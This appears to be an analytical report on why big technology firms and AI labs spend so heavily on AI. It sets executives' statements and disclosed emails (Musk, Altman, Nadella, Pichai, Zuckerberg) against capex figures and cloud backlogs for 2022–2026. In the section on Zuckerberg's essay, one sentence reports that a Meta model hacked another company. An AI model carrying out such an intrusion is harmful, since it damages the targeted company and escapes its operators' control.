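The survey evidence on fear of falling behind comes mainly from companies that buy AI rather than build it. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64 per cent agreed that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The executives surveyed reported that only about a quarter of their AI projects in recent years had delivered the expected return, yet they planned to increase their AI investment faster over the next two years.

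These answers fit a competitive bandwagon, but they also fit companies that are still learning to use a new technology and expect later projects to do better. The statement about falling behind covered technology in general and didn't specify behind whom, so an executive could agree with it whether they were worried about one competitor or the whole industry. IBM also sells AI systems and advice, so it benefits if executives believe their peers are hurrying.

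Executives' own jobs seem to matter too. In a 2025 Harris Poll survey of about 500 chief executives for Dataiku, which sells AI software, 74 per cent said they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to deliver measurable gains from AI. This supports one premise of reputational herding, that executives have something personal to lose, but it doesn't show that they would be safer if they failed along with everyone else.

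Smaller businesses have shown less alarm. When the US Census Bureau surveyed businesses of all sizes between September 2023 and February 2024, only about 5 per cent were using AI by the end, and the most common reason for not using it was that it didn't apply to the business. AI has improved a great deal since then, and many of those businesses have probably changed their minds, but the survey shows that chief executives of large companies are not typical buyers.

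These answers are not a reliable guide to the builders' motives, since builders commit themselves for much longer. The buyers' motives still affect the builders, because a sale made out of fear looks like any other sale in a developer's accounts. If banks buy AI because other banks have, the developer can truthfully say that it is building to meet demand. But if those banks are in something like a cascade, one credible report of poor results could stop new orders, however many banks had already signed up.

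## What executives have said about their motives

AI executives have explained their motives to investors, staff, journalists and juries, and most of their statements fit one of two categories. A statement counts as fear of a rival if the speaker gives a competitor as the reason to build or hurry, and as fear of irrelevance if the reason is a technology the company must not miss. This rule is easy to apply consistently because it relies only on wording, but it doesn't show whether the speaker was sincere.

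It also works poorly for statements that contain both reasons. In January 2018 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and board member, received a chart showing that Google had submitted far more papers to a leading AI conference than anyone else. He wrote to his colleagues that without drastic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's own posts.

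In April 2022, Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to colleagues that he didn't want the company to end up like IBM, with OpenAI in Microsoft's old position, GeekWire reported from the trial in May 2026. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the operating system of its first personal computer, and Microsoft went on to earn far more from PCs than IBM did.

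What would have ended each man's worry shows reasonably well whether he feared a rival or irrelevance. Musk feared a rival. If Google had stopped, he would have had little left to fear, because he saw no other company close to it. A secure niche for OpenAI would not have satisfied him, since he wanted a "counterweight to Google". Nadella mostly feared irrelevance, even though he named a company. If OpenAI had stopped, he would have lost the supplier of the technology Microsoft was counting on. He testified that he wanted access to the intellectual property the partnership produced and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge, which are both ways of securing a place for Microsoft.

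### Investors and the public

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave the best-known public statement of the fear of irrelevance in July 2024, when an analyst asked whether the industry might have built too many data centres by the following year. Pichai answered on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said that if Google built too much, it could use the spare capacity across its other products. In terms of the unequal-loss calculation, he was arguing that C was small and L was large.

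Pichai did not name a competitor. Earlier in the call he said the industry's models were converging on similar basic capabilities, which suggests he saw little lasting advantage in having the best one. But he also spoke of investing "to be at the front", so he was thinking about Google's rank to some extent. Also, an analyst who asks about waste wants reassurance, and this answer would have provided it whatever Google's real reasons were.

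On the same call, Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's chief financial officer, said that businesses and governments that don't focus on technological advancement "will be left behind". Google sells cloud services to both, so her warning also promoted its products.

In May 2025 a podcast host asked Pichai about four competitors: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Nadella. Pichai replied that "all of us are going to do well", and added that companies nobody had started yet might be among the biggest winners (Lake, 2025, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won't be just one winner*). If he believed this, he would have thought that Google could do nearly as well by following as by leading, and that the danger to it could come from a company that did not yet exist. But Google also had a legal reason to predict many winners, because a judge had found that it held an illegal monopoly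 in search and was deciding on a remedy.

By July 2026 Pichai had a different explanation for investors. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), he reported that cloud revenue had grown 82 per cent on "strong demand" for AI. His motive may have changed, or he may have had better sales to report. Shareholders who worry about waste will find customers more convincing than the risk of being left out.

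Zuckerberg made much the same argument as Pichai in September 2025, with larger numbers. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. He said a company that had planned for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in five years would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history if it was possible in three. He accepted that the AI boom might end in a collapse, as the railway and dot-com booms had.

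Under the rule, this counts as fear of irrelevance because Zuckerberg named a technology and no competitor. But he was less alarmed than that phrase implies. He acknowledged that Meta's survival didn't depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic needed to keep raising money. His example was also about entering two years late rather than staying out. A two-year delay would matter little if a latecomer could recover most of what it had missed, and "out of position" could describe a company in second place as well as an irrelevant one.

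A company selling shares to the public has to warn investors about what could go wrong. Anthropic, for example, warned in its prospectus that it could lose to its rivals. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the list of risks tends to be long no matter how worried the executives are.

Executives sometimes name a rival in public. In 2023 Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Microsoft then had a small share of the search market. Challengers have more reason than leaders to name a rival, because it makes them look bolder and doesn't give a smaller company free publicity.

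### Staff

In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to employees working on Gemini that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working about 60 hours a week, The New York Times reported. In the passages that became public, Brin didn't name anyone else in the race, so the rule can't be used to classify his memo. The word "final" suggests a finish line, and therefore a large ranking stake. But Brin also had an incentive to describe a race, because he wanted employees to work longer hours.

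Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 to strong reviews. Google had used the same phrase after ChatGPT appeared. According to The Wall Street Journal and The Information, Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants, and said that a forthcoming model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

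Altman's memo is better evidence of fear of a rival than Brin's, because OpenAI delayed a new source of income just after one competitor's release. But OpenAI's immediate aim was to keep the users of an existing product. A company can do that by making the product faster or more pleasant to use, so a code red of this kind doesn't necessarily bring forward the next big training run.

In September 2025, a Microsoft employee asked Satya Nadella why the company felt "colder, more rigid". Nadella answered that he was "haunted" by Digital Equipment Corporation, a once-dominant computer maker that disappeared, in his account, because it failed to embrace new technology such as a simpler type of processor (Firstpost's *Satya Nadella says he's 'haunted' by AI threat*, 2025). His answer closely fits fear of irrelevance, since Digital ceased to exist in 1998 and was no longer a rival.

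But Microsoft had laid off thousands of people that year, and the story also helped to justify a harsher workplace. In a memo two months earlier, Nadella had compared the moment to the PC revolution of the early 1990s and told employees they might look back on it as the time when they had the most impact, GeekWire reported. He presented the same shift as an opportunity in July and a threat in September, so the tone of either message doesn't reliably show how worried he was.

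### What OpenAI's founders wrote about Google

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is close to pure fear of a rival, because he asked only that somebody else should win. But he was also hoping to recruit Musk, and may have led with the reason most likely to persuade him. The Verge (2026) described Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, as "a constant figure of fear" for Musk and others at OpenAI.

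That fear affected what the founders were willing to spend. In a November 2015 message that OpenAI later published, Musk said he wanted to announce funding of $1 billion instead of $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff. He asked Musk to approve pay rises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year for everyone, and OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the next day. Musk told the new team that organisations they knew well, which he did not name, had them "outmanned and outgunned".

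In February 2016 Musk called for more urgency because he thought DeepMind probably had more than a 10 per cent chance of creating a true artificial mind within two or three years. Two days later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked him whether to raise some job offers. Musk told him to offer more or they would "get whipped by Deepmind", and added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

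These exchanges are valuable because they connect a named competitor with a decision about money within days, but they may exaggerate the competitor's importance. Any employer raises pay when another tries to hire its staff, so the raises show fear of losing researchers to DeepMind more clearly than fear of what DeepMind would build.

OpenAI's founders kept comparing themselves with Google as they needed more computing power. In December 2016, Musk complained to colleagues at his company Neuralink that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI's non-profit structure had reduced its sense of urgency (The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, argued for buying specialised chips that would put it on "an almost equal footing with Google".

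That September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They then objected that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI would let Musk himself become a dictator. Since they had the same worry about Musk, their fear was of anyone having absolute control, even though they had named a particular rival.

When Musk gave his warning in January 2018, he also backed a remedy that served his own interests. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work on AI at Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote that OpenAI could not raise enough money to "seriously compete with Google" and suggested attaching it to Tesla, and Musk agreed. Brockman also wanted a major expansion, but of OpenAI itself, and he opposed racing without regard for the danger: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left the board the next month. In December he estimated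 that OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change.

A follower who quits because the leader seems out of reach is behaving much as the patent-race models predict. The others carried on, and the founders' fear of Google evidently didn't stop OpenAI from doing some of its work on Google's computers. According to GeekWire, OpenAI bought computing power from Google for a project to play the video game Dota 2 after Microsoft declined to provide more.

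Musk repeated the original reason in court in April 2026. He said that when OpenAI began, Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By the time he said this, he owned a competitor to OpenAI and was suing it, but his emails from the founding period support him. The jury did not have to judge the founders' motives because it agreed with OpenAI's lawyers that Musk had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

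### What the founders told everyone else

In public, the same people did not mention Google. Brockman wrote in November 2015 that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to talk about humanity winning instead of any one company, because he thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. In their draft opening for the launch announcement, Musk and Altman warned against concentrated power but did not name anyone who might hold it. In April 2016, two months after admitting that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, Musk prepared a reply for a New York Times journalist in which he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI so that no "one company or person" would control AI.

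In its 2018 charter, OpenAI gave a different reason for being at the frontier. It argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This is fear of irrelevance, specifically fear of losing influence. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. An organisation that cared only about its own position could hardly make that promise sincerely, but one that feared a particular competitor could, as long as it got to decide whose values were aligned.

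In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment. In the announcement Altman drafted, OpenAI said it needed money because of the "exponential growth of compute investments in the field". Altman again named no competitor, although fourteen months earlier Musk and Karpathy had discussed the same need almost entirely in terms of Google.

By October 2022 OpenAI had its own lead to defend. Altman told its board that he wanted to release a small open language model soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (Willison, 2026). He thought this would discourage others, including the British developer Stability AI, from releasing models as powerful and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Economists would call this pre-emption. The words "or someone else" show that he was worried about other developers besides Stability. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month but,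 despite the urgency of his message, did not publish such a model until August 2025.

### Microsoft's reasons for backing OpenAI

Microsoft's files contain several explanations for one series of investments. OpenAI sought computing power that would cost about $300 million at list prices, and Microsoft said no. The head of Microsoft's cloud business had replied that a deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Microsoft on the way out, but he doubted that avoiding this was worth the price (Windows Central).

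Scott had changed his mind by June 2019. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI laboratories while they were competing at games. After looking into the gap between Microsoft and Google, he "got very, very worried". Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a language model whose design Google had already published, because Microsoft's computing infrastructure was inadequate. Meanwhile, Google had put BERT to use in its search engine and moved on to larger models. Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind".

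Nadella forwarded the email to his chief financial officer, saying it explained why he wanted "us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. Few documents link a large AI investment so directly to fear of a named rival, since Nadella gave that reason at the time. Still, most of the email's four pages remain redacted, and Scott may have given other reasons in them. OpenAI had also only just become a company that Microsoft could invest in.

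Nadella's email about IBM came three years later and concerned dependence on OpenAI more than Google's lead. He testified that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. He also said Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency". The Next Web article *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* called the investment a survival bet. But in January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the board a projection of a $92 billion return on $13 billion invested. Nadella said in court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

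Microsoft may well have invested for all of these reasons, but each writer gave the one most relevant to his readers. Scott was arguing for building up Microsoft's AI, and Smith was writing to directors who wanted to know what the investment would earn. Anyone who had found only one of these documents would have been confident in an incomplete account of Microsoft's motives.

### Two readings of Zuckerberg's essay

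In August 2026 Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long Meta essay arguing that the gravest danger from superintelligence is that a single company, government or AI system will control it. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss.

At face value, the essay expresses fear of control by others. Zuckerberg expects that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. Such a system might produce a hundred times as much intelligence per unit of electricity, so its owner could overpower everyone else with only a fraction of the world's computers. He concludes that Meta and others must build enough computing power to prevent this. He would still worry if one laboratory withdrew, because another could take control instead, so his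 worry is closer to fear of irrelevance than to fear of a rival.

The essay's proposals also suit a company that is behind. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that they "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Zuckerberg wants to protect distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a better one. He wants fewer restrictions on training data, which Meta is being sued over, and continued export controls on chips, which hold back Chinese competitors. He opposes anything that would delay American models, and he published the essay days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). The trade publication PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's AI. Platformer's columnist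 has an interest too, having disclosed an engagement to an employee of Anthropic, one of the companies that distillation would hurt.

If Meta ever takes the lead, Zuckerberg would go on letting others copy its models if he feared concentrated control, but would stop if he had only wanted to catch up. He writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", so sharing would mean giving up a valuable advantage. Meta has also been inconsistent about openness, since his promise to "resume" releasing open models suggests that it had stopped. On the other hand, he opposes restricting access to foreign open models, even though a ban would remove some of the strongest competition for Meta's own.

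I think the second reading explains more of the essay's proposals, but the fear could still be sincere, since the company that is behind has the most reason to worry about who will be in control. On either reading, Zuckerberg is concerned about Meta's place among several companies and doesn't single out any of them.

He names only one competitor, China. He argues that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead, an argument that governments tend to find persuasive. He may also believe it, since executives worry about China in private too. In July 2017 Musk warned Sutskever and Brockman that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", though he feared theft rather than losing a race.

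### Whether executives name rivals more often in private

Private documents name competitors more often than public statements do, at least among 33 prominent statements that give a reason to build, hire, spend or hurry.

| Audience | Statements | Statements that name a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages disclosed through lawsuits | 18 | 16 |
| Staff | 4 | 1 |
| Investors, journalists and the public | 9 | 2 |
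| Courts, in testimony | 2 | 2 |

China counts as a competitor here, which adds one private message and Zuckerberg's essay to the count. The count excludes Anthropic's prospectus, because a company has to describe its competition in a prospectus. It also excludes Pichai's remarks of May 2025 and July 2026, because he gave neither fear as a reason.

The difference is large, but the 18 private messages are much weaker evidence than they seem. Fifteen came from OpenAI's founders and their circle, including eight from Musk, and 12 of the 16 that mention a competitor refer to Google or DeepMind. The messages are better treated as evidence about two cases, OpenAI and Microsoft.

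Lawyers and publicists also chose which messages to reveal. OpenAI published emails to show that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company, and his calls for money and urgency supported that claim. Musk's lawyers produced Nadella's email about IBM. Scott's email became evidence in the US government's case against Google (Fortune, 2024). Google probably introduced it, since its exhibit number begins with "DX", which normally marks a defendant's exhibit. Google would have benefited from showing that Microsoft had fallen behind through its own slowness. Messages about customers or scientific curiosity would have been less useful to these parties.

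The companies' positions may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI before 2020 and Microsoft in 2019 were both chasing Google, and followers naturally talk about the leader. Pichai had no single company to chase when he spoke to investors in 2024. Comparing what the same people said in private and in public avoids this problem. OpenAI's founders and their circle named a competitor in 13 of 15 private messages but in none of the four public statements, partly because Brockman wanted to appear neutral.

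A public statement that names no rival is weak evidence that the speaker doesn't fear one. Private messages can be biased too, because people asking for money or approval choose the reasons most likely to persuade. The best check would be private messages a company wrote while it was ahead. Altman's email about Stability comes closest, and in it he worried about both Stability and future competitors.

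## What the spending shows

Executives can easily exaggerate or hide their worries in what they say, but capital spending is harder to fake because a company that builds an unwanted data centre loses billions. Spending is also easy to observe, since listed companies report it every quarter and usually publish a forecast for the year, known as guidance.

The table gives capital spending by calendar year, in billions of dollars, for the four companies with the largest budgets. The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' own reports. The last column is their guidance at the end of October 2026, as collected in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

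| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 |
| **Alphabet** | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| **Microsoft** | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| **Meta** | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| **All four** | 150 | 150 | 245 | 410 | 720–740 |

Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The companies also count spending differently. For example, Microsoft includes assets it acquires through finance leases, and Amazon includes warehouses, robots and satellites.

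Other published totals are higher because they include more companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gets $828 billion for 2026 by taking the top of each range and including as much as $88 billion from SpaceX. Klein's figure of a trillion dollars a year also includes Oracle and is the third quarter's spending multiplied by four. By Klein's count, American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5 per cent of national output in that quarter, about twice its average from 2009 to 2024.

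Total spending did not rise in the first year after ChatGPT. Google declared its "code red" in December 2022, yet Alphabet's capital spending grew by only about 2 per cent in 2023. Amazon and Meta cut theirs. Only Microsoft, which was supplying OpenAI, spent much more. Because data centres take so long to build, a company's alarm in one year may not raise its recorded spending until the next. Alphabet's quarterly spending did rise during 2023, from $6.3 billion in the first quarter to $11 billion in the last.

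### What each explanation predicts

Every explanation for the race predicts large budgets. They differ over which news should make a company change its budget.

| Explanation | What capex should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear of a rival** | One competitor's moves, beyond any response to news that affects everybody | The company carries on as before when that competitor slows down |
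| **Fear of irrelevance** | News about the technology, whoever made it, even at companies with little outside demand | A company with no other way to keep its place spends little |
| **Customer demand** | Order backlogs and shortages | Spending keeps rising long after orders fall |
| **Herding** | The budgets of the rest of the group | Budgets drift apart while the companies face similar conditions |

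Some events fit two rows. ChatGPT's release was both news about the technology and a move by one competitor. During a shortage, a company may buy chips early because its customers are waiting or because it expects a competitor to take the chips.

### The case for escalation

In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, argued that the cloud companies were spending in response to one another. He asked readers to imagine that they owned the only AI company in the world and knew that AI would matter as much as the internet. Cahn thought such an owner would take their time. They would earn some revenue first, see how new cooling systems performed, and avoid committing to several years of construction while chips and models were still changing. He concluded that the real dispute about capital spending was over its speed, which optimism about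 AI couldn't fully explain.

In Cahn's account, each time Microsoft escalates, Amazon has a reason to keep up, and vice versa. Scarce land, power and labour add to the pressure, because whatever one company doesn't buy, another will. Smaller companies feel even more desperate, since they may never get a second chance to enter. Cahn also suggests that the largest companies may overbuild as a defence, because only a company that can survive a big write-off can afford to compete with them.

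In Cahn's hypothesis, the three largest cloud companies fear particular rivals, while the smaller ones fear irrelevance. But his thought experiment removes competition for customers as well as fear. A monopolist's customers have to wait for new capacity, whereas Amazon's can go to Microsoft, so even a company that cared only about sales would build faster with competitors than without them. Cahn also offers no dates or figures to show that one company's announcement changed another's plans.

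The investment firm Cornell Capital Group has a simpler version, which treats the spending as a prisoner's dilemma. 龙 summarises it in *从“囚徒困境”到“反身性”*, a Chinese analysis of how companies finance AI. The two versions predict different things. If Cahn is right, Amazon's budget should change when Microsoft's does. In a strict prisoner's dilemma it shouldn't, because Amazon would invest just as heavily whatever Microsoft did. A study that found no response to rivals' budgets would count against Cahn's version but not against Cornell's.

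### Budgets announced a week apart

The announcements of early 2026 look like escalation. Meta said it would spend $115–135 billion that year, nearly double its 2025 figure. A week later, Alphabet set a new high with a plan for $175–185 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*). Amazon announced $200 billion the same month.

However, companies can't plan tens of billions of dollars of construction in a week. The announcements came close together because these companies all publish their results within a few weeks of each other every quarter. Their announcements would therefore look like responses to one another even if the companies paid no attention to each other.

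In early 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had given up leases and plans for a large amount of data-centre capacity. Microsoft's capital spending fell from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the next. If Google and Meta had been racing mainly against Microsoft, they could have slowed down a little. Instead, according to TD Cowen, they took over some of the capacity Microsoft had dropped.

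That is evidence against fear of Microsoft in particular, but not against fear of OpenAI, which was turning to other suppliers at the time and needed no less computing power than before. Google and Meta may also just have wanted buildings with electricity, which were hard to find.

The four companies' budgets have moved closer together, as herding predicts. The largest budget was about twice the smallest in 2024, 1.8 times in 2025 and 1.6 times in 2026, using the midpoints of the 2026 ranges. The two companies that spent least in 2025, Meta and Alphabet, planned the biggest percentage increases for 2026. But the sample is small, and Alphabet had another reason to catch up, because its cloud business was growing fastest.

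### Orders and shortages

Alphabet gives the clearest account of how a company bases its budget on demand. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, explains in a conference transcript (Alphabet, 2026) that the company first adds up what its own products and cloud customers need, then works out how much computing power that requires and what it will cost. Alphabet planned to devote just over half of its machine learning computing power in 2026 to the cloud business. It had expected to spend about $75 billion in 2025 but spent $91 billion, partly because demand was higher than expected and partly because faster construction can bring spending forward.

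The large cloud providers' backlogs, the business that customers have contracted for but not yet received, have grown quickly. Alphabet's more than doubled during 2025 to $240 billion, and its cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Microsoft's backlog had reached $677 billion by then, up 73 per cent in a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%*). Amazon's stood at $578 billion and had at least doubled, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on Amazon's call with investors.

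All three companies also describe shortages. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Executives have a strong incentive to tell investors that demand is high, but it would be hard to double cloud revenue without real customers.

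Demand doesn't predict very well how much each company raised its capex guidance. Alphabet's cloud revenue grew fastest and its guidance rose most, by about 119 per cent over 2025. But Amazon's guidance rose 72 per cent and Microsoft's only 44, although Microsoft's cloud business was growing faster, at 48 per cent against Amazon's 39. Amazon may be building for the longer term, since Jassy expects cloud sales to grow by 40 per cent in each of the next two years.

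Falling orders would be a better test, and Microsoft has nearly provided one. The value of its new commercial bookings fell 12 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), while it prepared to raise capex above $50 billion the next quarter. But the fall mostly reflects one very large order a year earlier, and the backlog still equalled more than seven quarters of Microsoft's total revenue, so the company could keep building for a while just to deliver what it had already sold.

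The larger difficulty is that backlogs can explain why cloud companies build, but not why the laboratories want so much capacity. At the start of 2026 Microsoft said that about 45 per cent of its backlog came from OpenAI. Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Herrera. Microsoft can build to fill these orders without fearing a rival. But if OpenAI ordered the capacity because it feared Google, fear of a rival is still part of why the data centre was built.

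### Meta's missing cloud customers

Between 2022 and 2025, Meta had no cloud business comparable to those of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, and so no large backlog from outside customers. Its capex still more than doubled over those years, and it planned to nearly double it again in 2026. Meta's budget would be very hard to explain if customer demand meant only demand for rented computing.

Fear of irrelevance can explain Meta's spending on AI. Meta depends on phones and app stores that Apple and Google control, and its managers have good reason to avoid the same position in AI. In October 2026, the company said it would move investment from its loss-making virtual reality business into AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Virtual reality was Meta's previous attempt to own a new platform.

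Meta does have its own use for computing power, however. It predicts which posts and advertisements to show billions of people, and better predictions bring in more money. Its revenue grew 26 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Amin Mrini, an analyst whom 龙 cites, credits AI with improving how Meta targets advertisements and measures their results. Advertisers could pay for a good part of the hardware even if nobody at Meta worried about superintelligence. Meta's capex total doesn't separate the chips that rank advertisements from those that train frontier models.

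A rival also influenced Meta's early spending. Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that Meta had bought many of its early AI chips in 2022 because it was behind TikTok in recommending short videos, and had ordered twice what it needed so that it wouldn't be caught unprepared again. Half the order was meant to help Meta catch up with TikTok, and the other half, of the same chips, was insurance against something it couldn't yet identify.

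Among the large spenders, Meta is the best example of fear of irrelevance, though its lack of cloud customers makes the case look more conclusive than it is. Its spending grew fastest after its advertising systems had already recovered from the trouble with TikTok, and this timing is the strongest part of the evidence.

### Apple as a customer

Apple could have afforded a budget like Meta's but chose a smaller one. Its capex stayed between $9 billion and $13 billion in every fiscal year from 2022 to 2025, and in 2025 it was less than a fifth of Meta's.

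By January 2026 Apple had arranged to use Google's AI in its assistant, Siri, and in other services. Bloomberg had earlier put the price at about $1 billion a year. By autumn Apple was also running AI on Google's own chips, as Alphabet disclosed with its third-quarter results (Subhani, 2026, *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*). Apple could still offer AI after staying out of the building boom, with no obvious harm to sales. Its revenue rose 16 per cent to a record $143.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

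Simple herding doesn't explain Apple's spending well. Its executives could see every other large technology company's budget, but Apple's spending hardly moved while the group's multiplied. Fear of irrelevance explains this better, because Apple had less reason to feel it. With more than two billion devices in use, Apple has something to offer any AI developer and can buy the technology it needs. But customer demand explains the spending equally well, since Apple doesn't rent out computers and so had no orders to fill.

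The arrangement carries a risk that capex figures don't show. Apple now relies on Google, whose Android system competes with the iPhone, for an important feature. If AI assistants replace apps as the main way people use their phones, Apple may regret not having a leading model of its own. Still, its experience so far shows that a company in a strong position could postpone deciding whether to build one for at least three years after ChatGPT's release.

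### The weeks after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, as investors concluded that AI companies might need far fewer chips.

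When a cheaper method appears, a company that wants only a place in the industry should cut its budget, while one that wants to lead should not. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft did not cut theirs. Meta announced on 24 January that it would spend $60–65 billion in 2025. In early February, Alphabet announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Microsoft, which had forecast by fiscal year, kept to its plan. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon each ended 2025 well above the amounts they had announced.

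These budgets were largely settled before R1 appeared, so the lack of cuts is weaker evidence of wanting to lead than it looks. Meta announced its budget four days after the release, before the stock market panic. Even if executives had changed their minds at once, they could not have cancelled much that was already under construction.

Companies also argued that people would use more AI as it got cheaper. Total spending on AI rises only if use grows by a larger percentage than the price falls. The investor Citrini, quoted by 龙, cites Anthropic data in which a 10 per cent fall in the cost of a task is associated with only about 3 per cent more use. At that rate, customers' total spending would fall by about 7 per cent. The estimate may miss uses that nobody had thought of when AI was more expensive, and cloud revenue grew quickly afterwards. Still, it suggests that demand alone was a weaker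 reason for confidence in February 2025 than companies implied.

The quickest reaction to DeepSeek came in product launches. Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. A laboratory can change a release date in days, so fear of a particular rival should affect release dates long before it affects construction.

### When investors objected

In autumn 2026 the spending became harder to defend to investors, who were watching free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and capex. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that third-quarter free cash flow was negative at four of the five largest spenders (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX) and positive only at Microsoft.

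| | Capex in the quarter | Free cash flow | 2026 guidance | Shares after the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | Lower end raised by $5bn | Rose at first, then fell |
| **Microsoft** | $45.2bn | Positive | Cut from $175bn to about $170bn | Rose |
| **Alphabet** | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | Unchanged | Fell almost 13% |
| **Amazon** | $75.9bn | −$42.4bn over 12 months | Unchanged | Fell about 7% |

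Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value on 29 October, which Chittum calls the worst trading day in its history. Capital spending was only part of the reason. Google Search revenue grew 12 per cent when analysts had expected 15, and some investors feared that AI was hurting the search business. The next day the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion, partly because the chipmaker Intel had given a poor forecast.

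Guidance hardly changed, but this is weak evidence of how companies respond to investors, because they published it with their results, before the shares fell. Microsoft's cut may have reflected late deliveries rather than restraint. The company had forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the quarter, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), and Hood blamed the shortfall, which was about as large as the cut, on outside suppliers who delivered capacity late.

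The previous summer is a better test. Alphabet's shares fell 7 per cent in a day in July after it raised its capital spending plan, according to The Information's *Wall Street Sends Google a Message*, though oil prices and the war with Iran were also pulling the market down. Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion the same month. Three months later, Alphabet had kept its higher figure and Meta had raised the bottom of its spending range. If executives had been investing mainly to please shareholders, some should have wavered by then.

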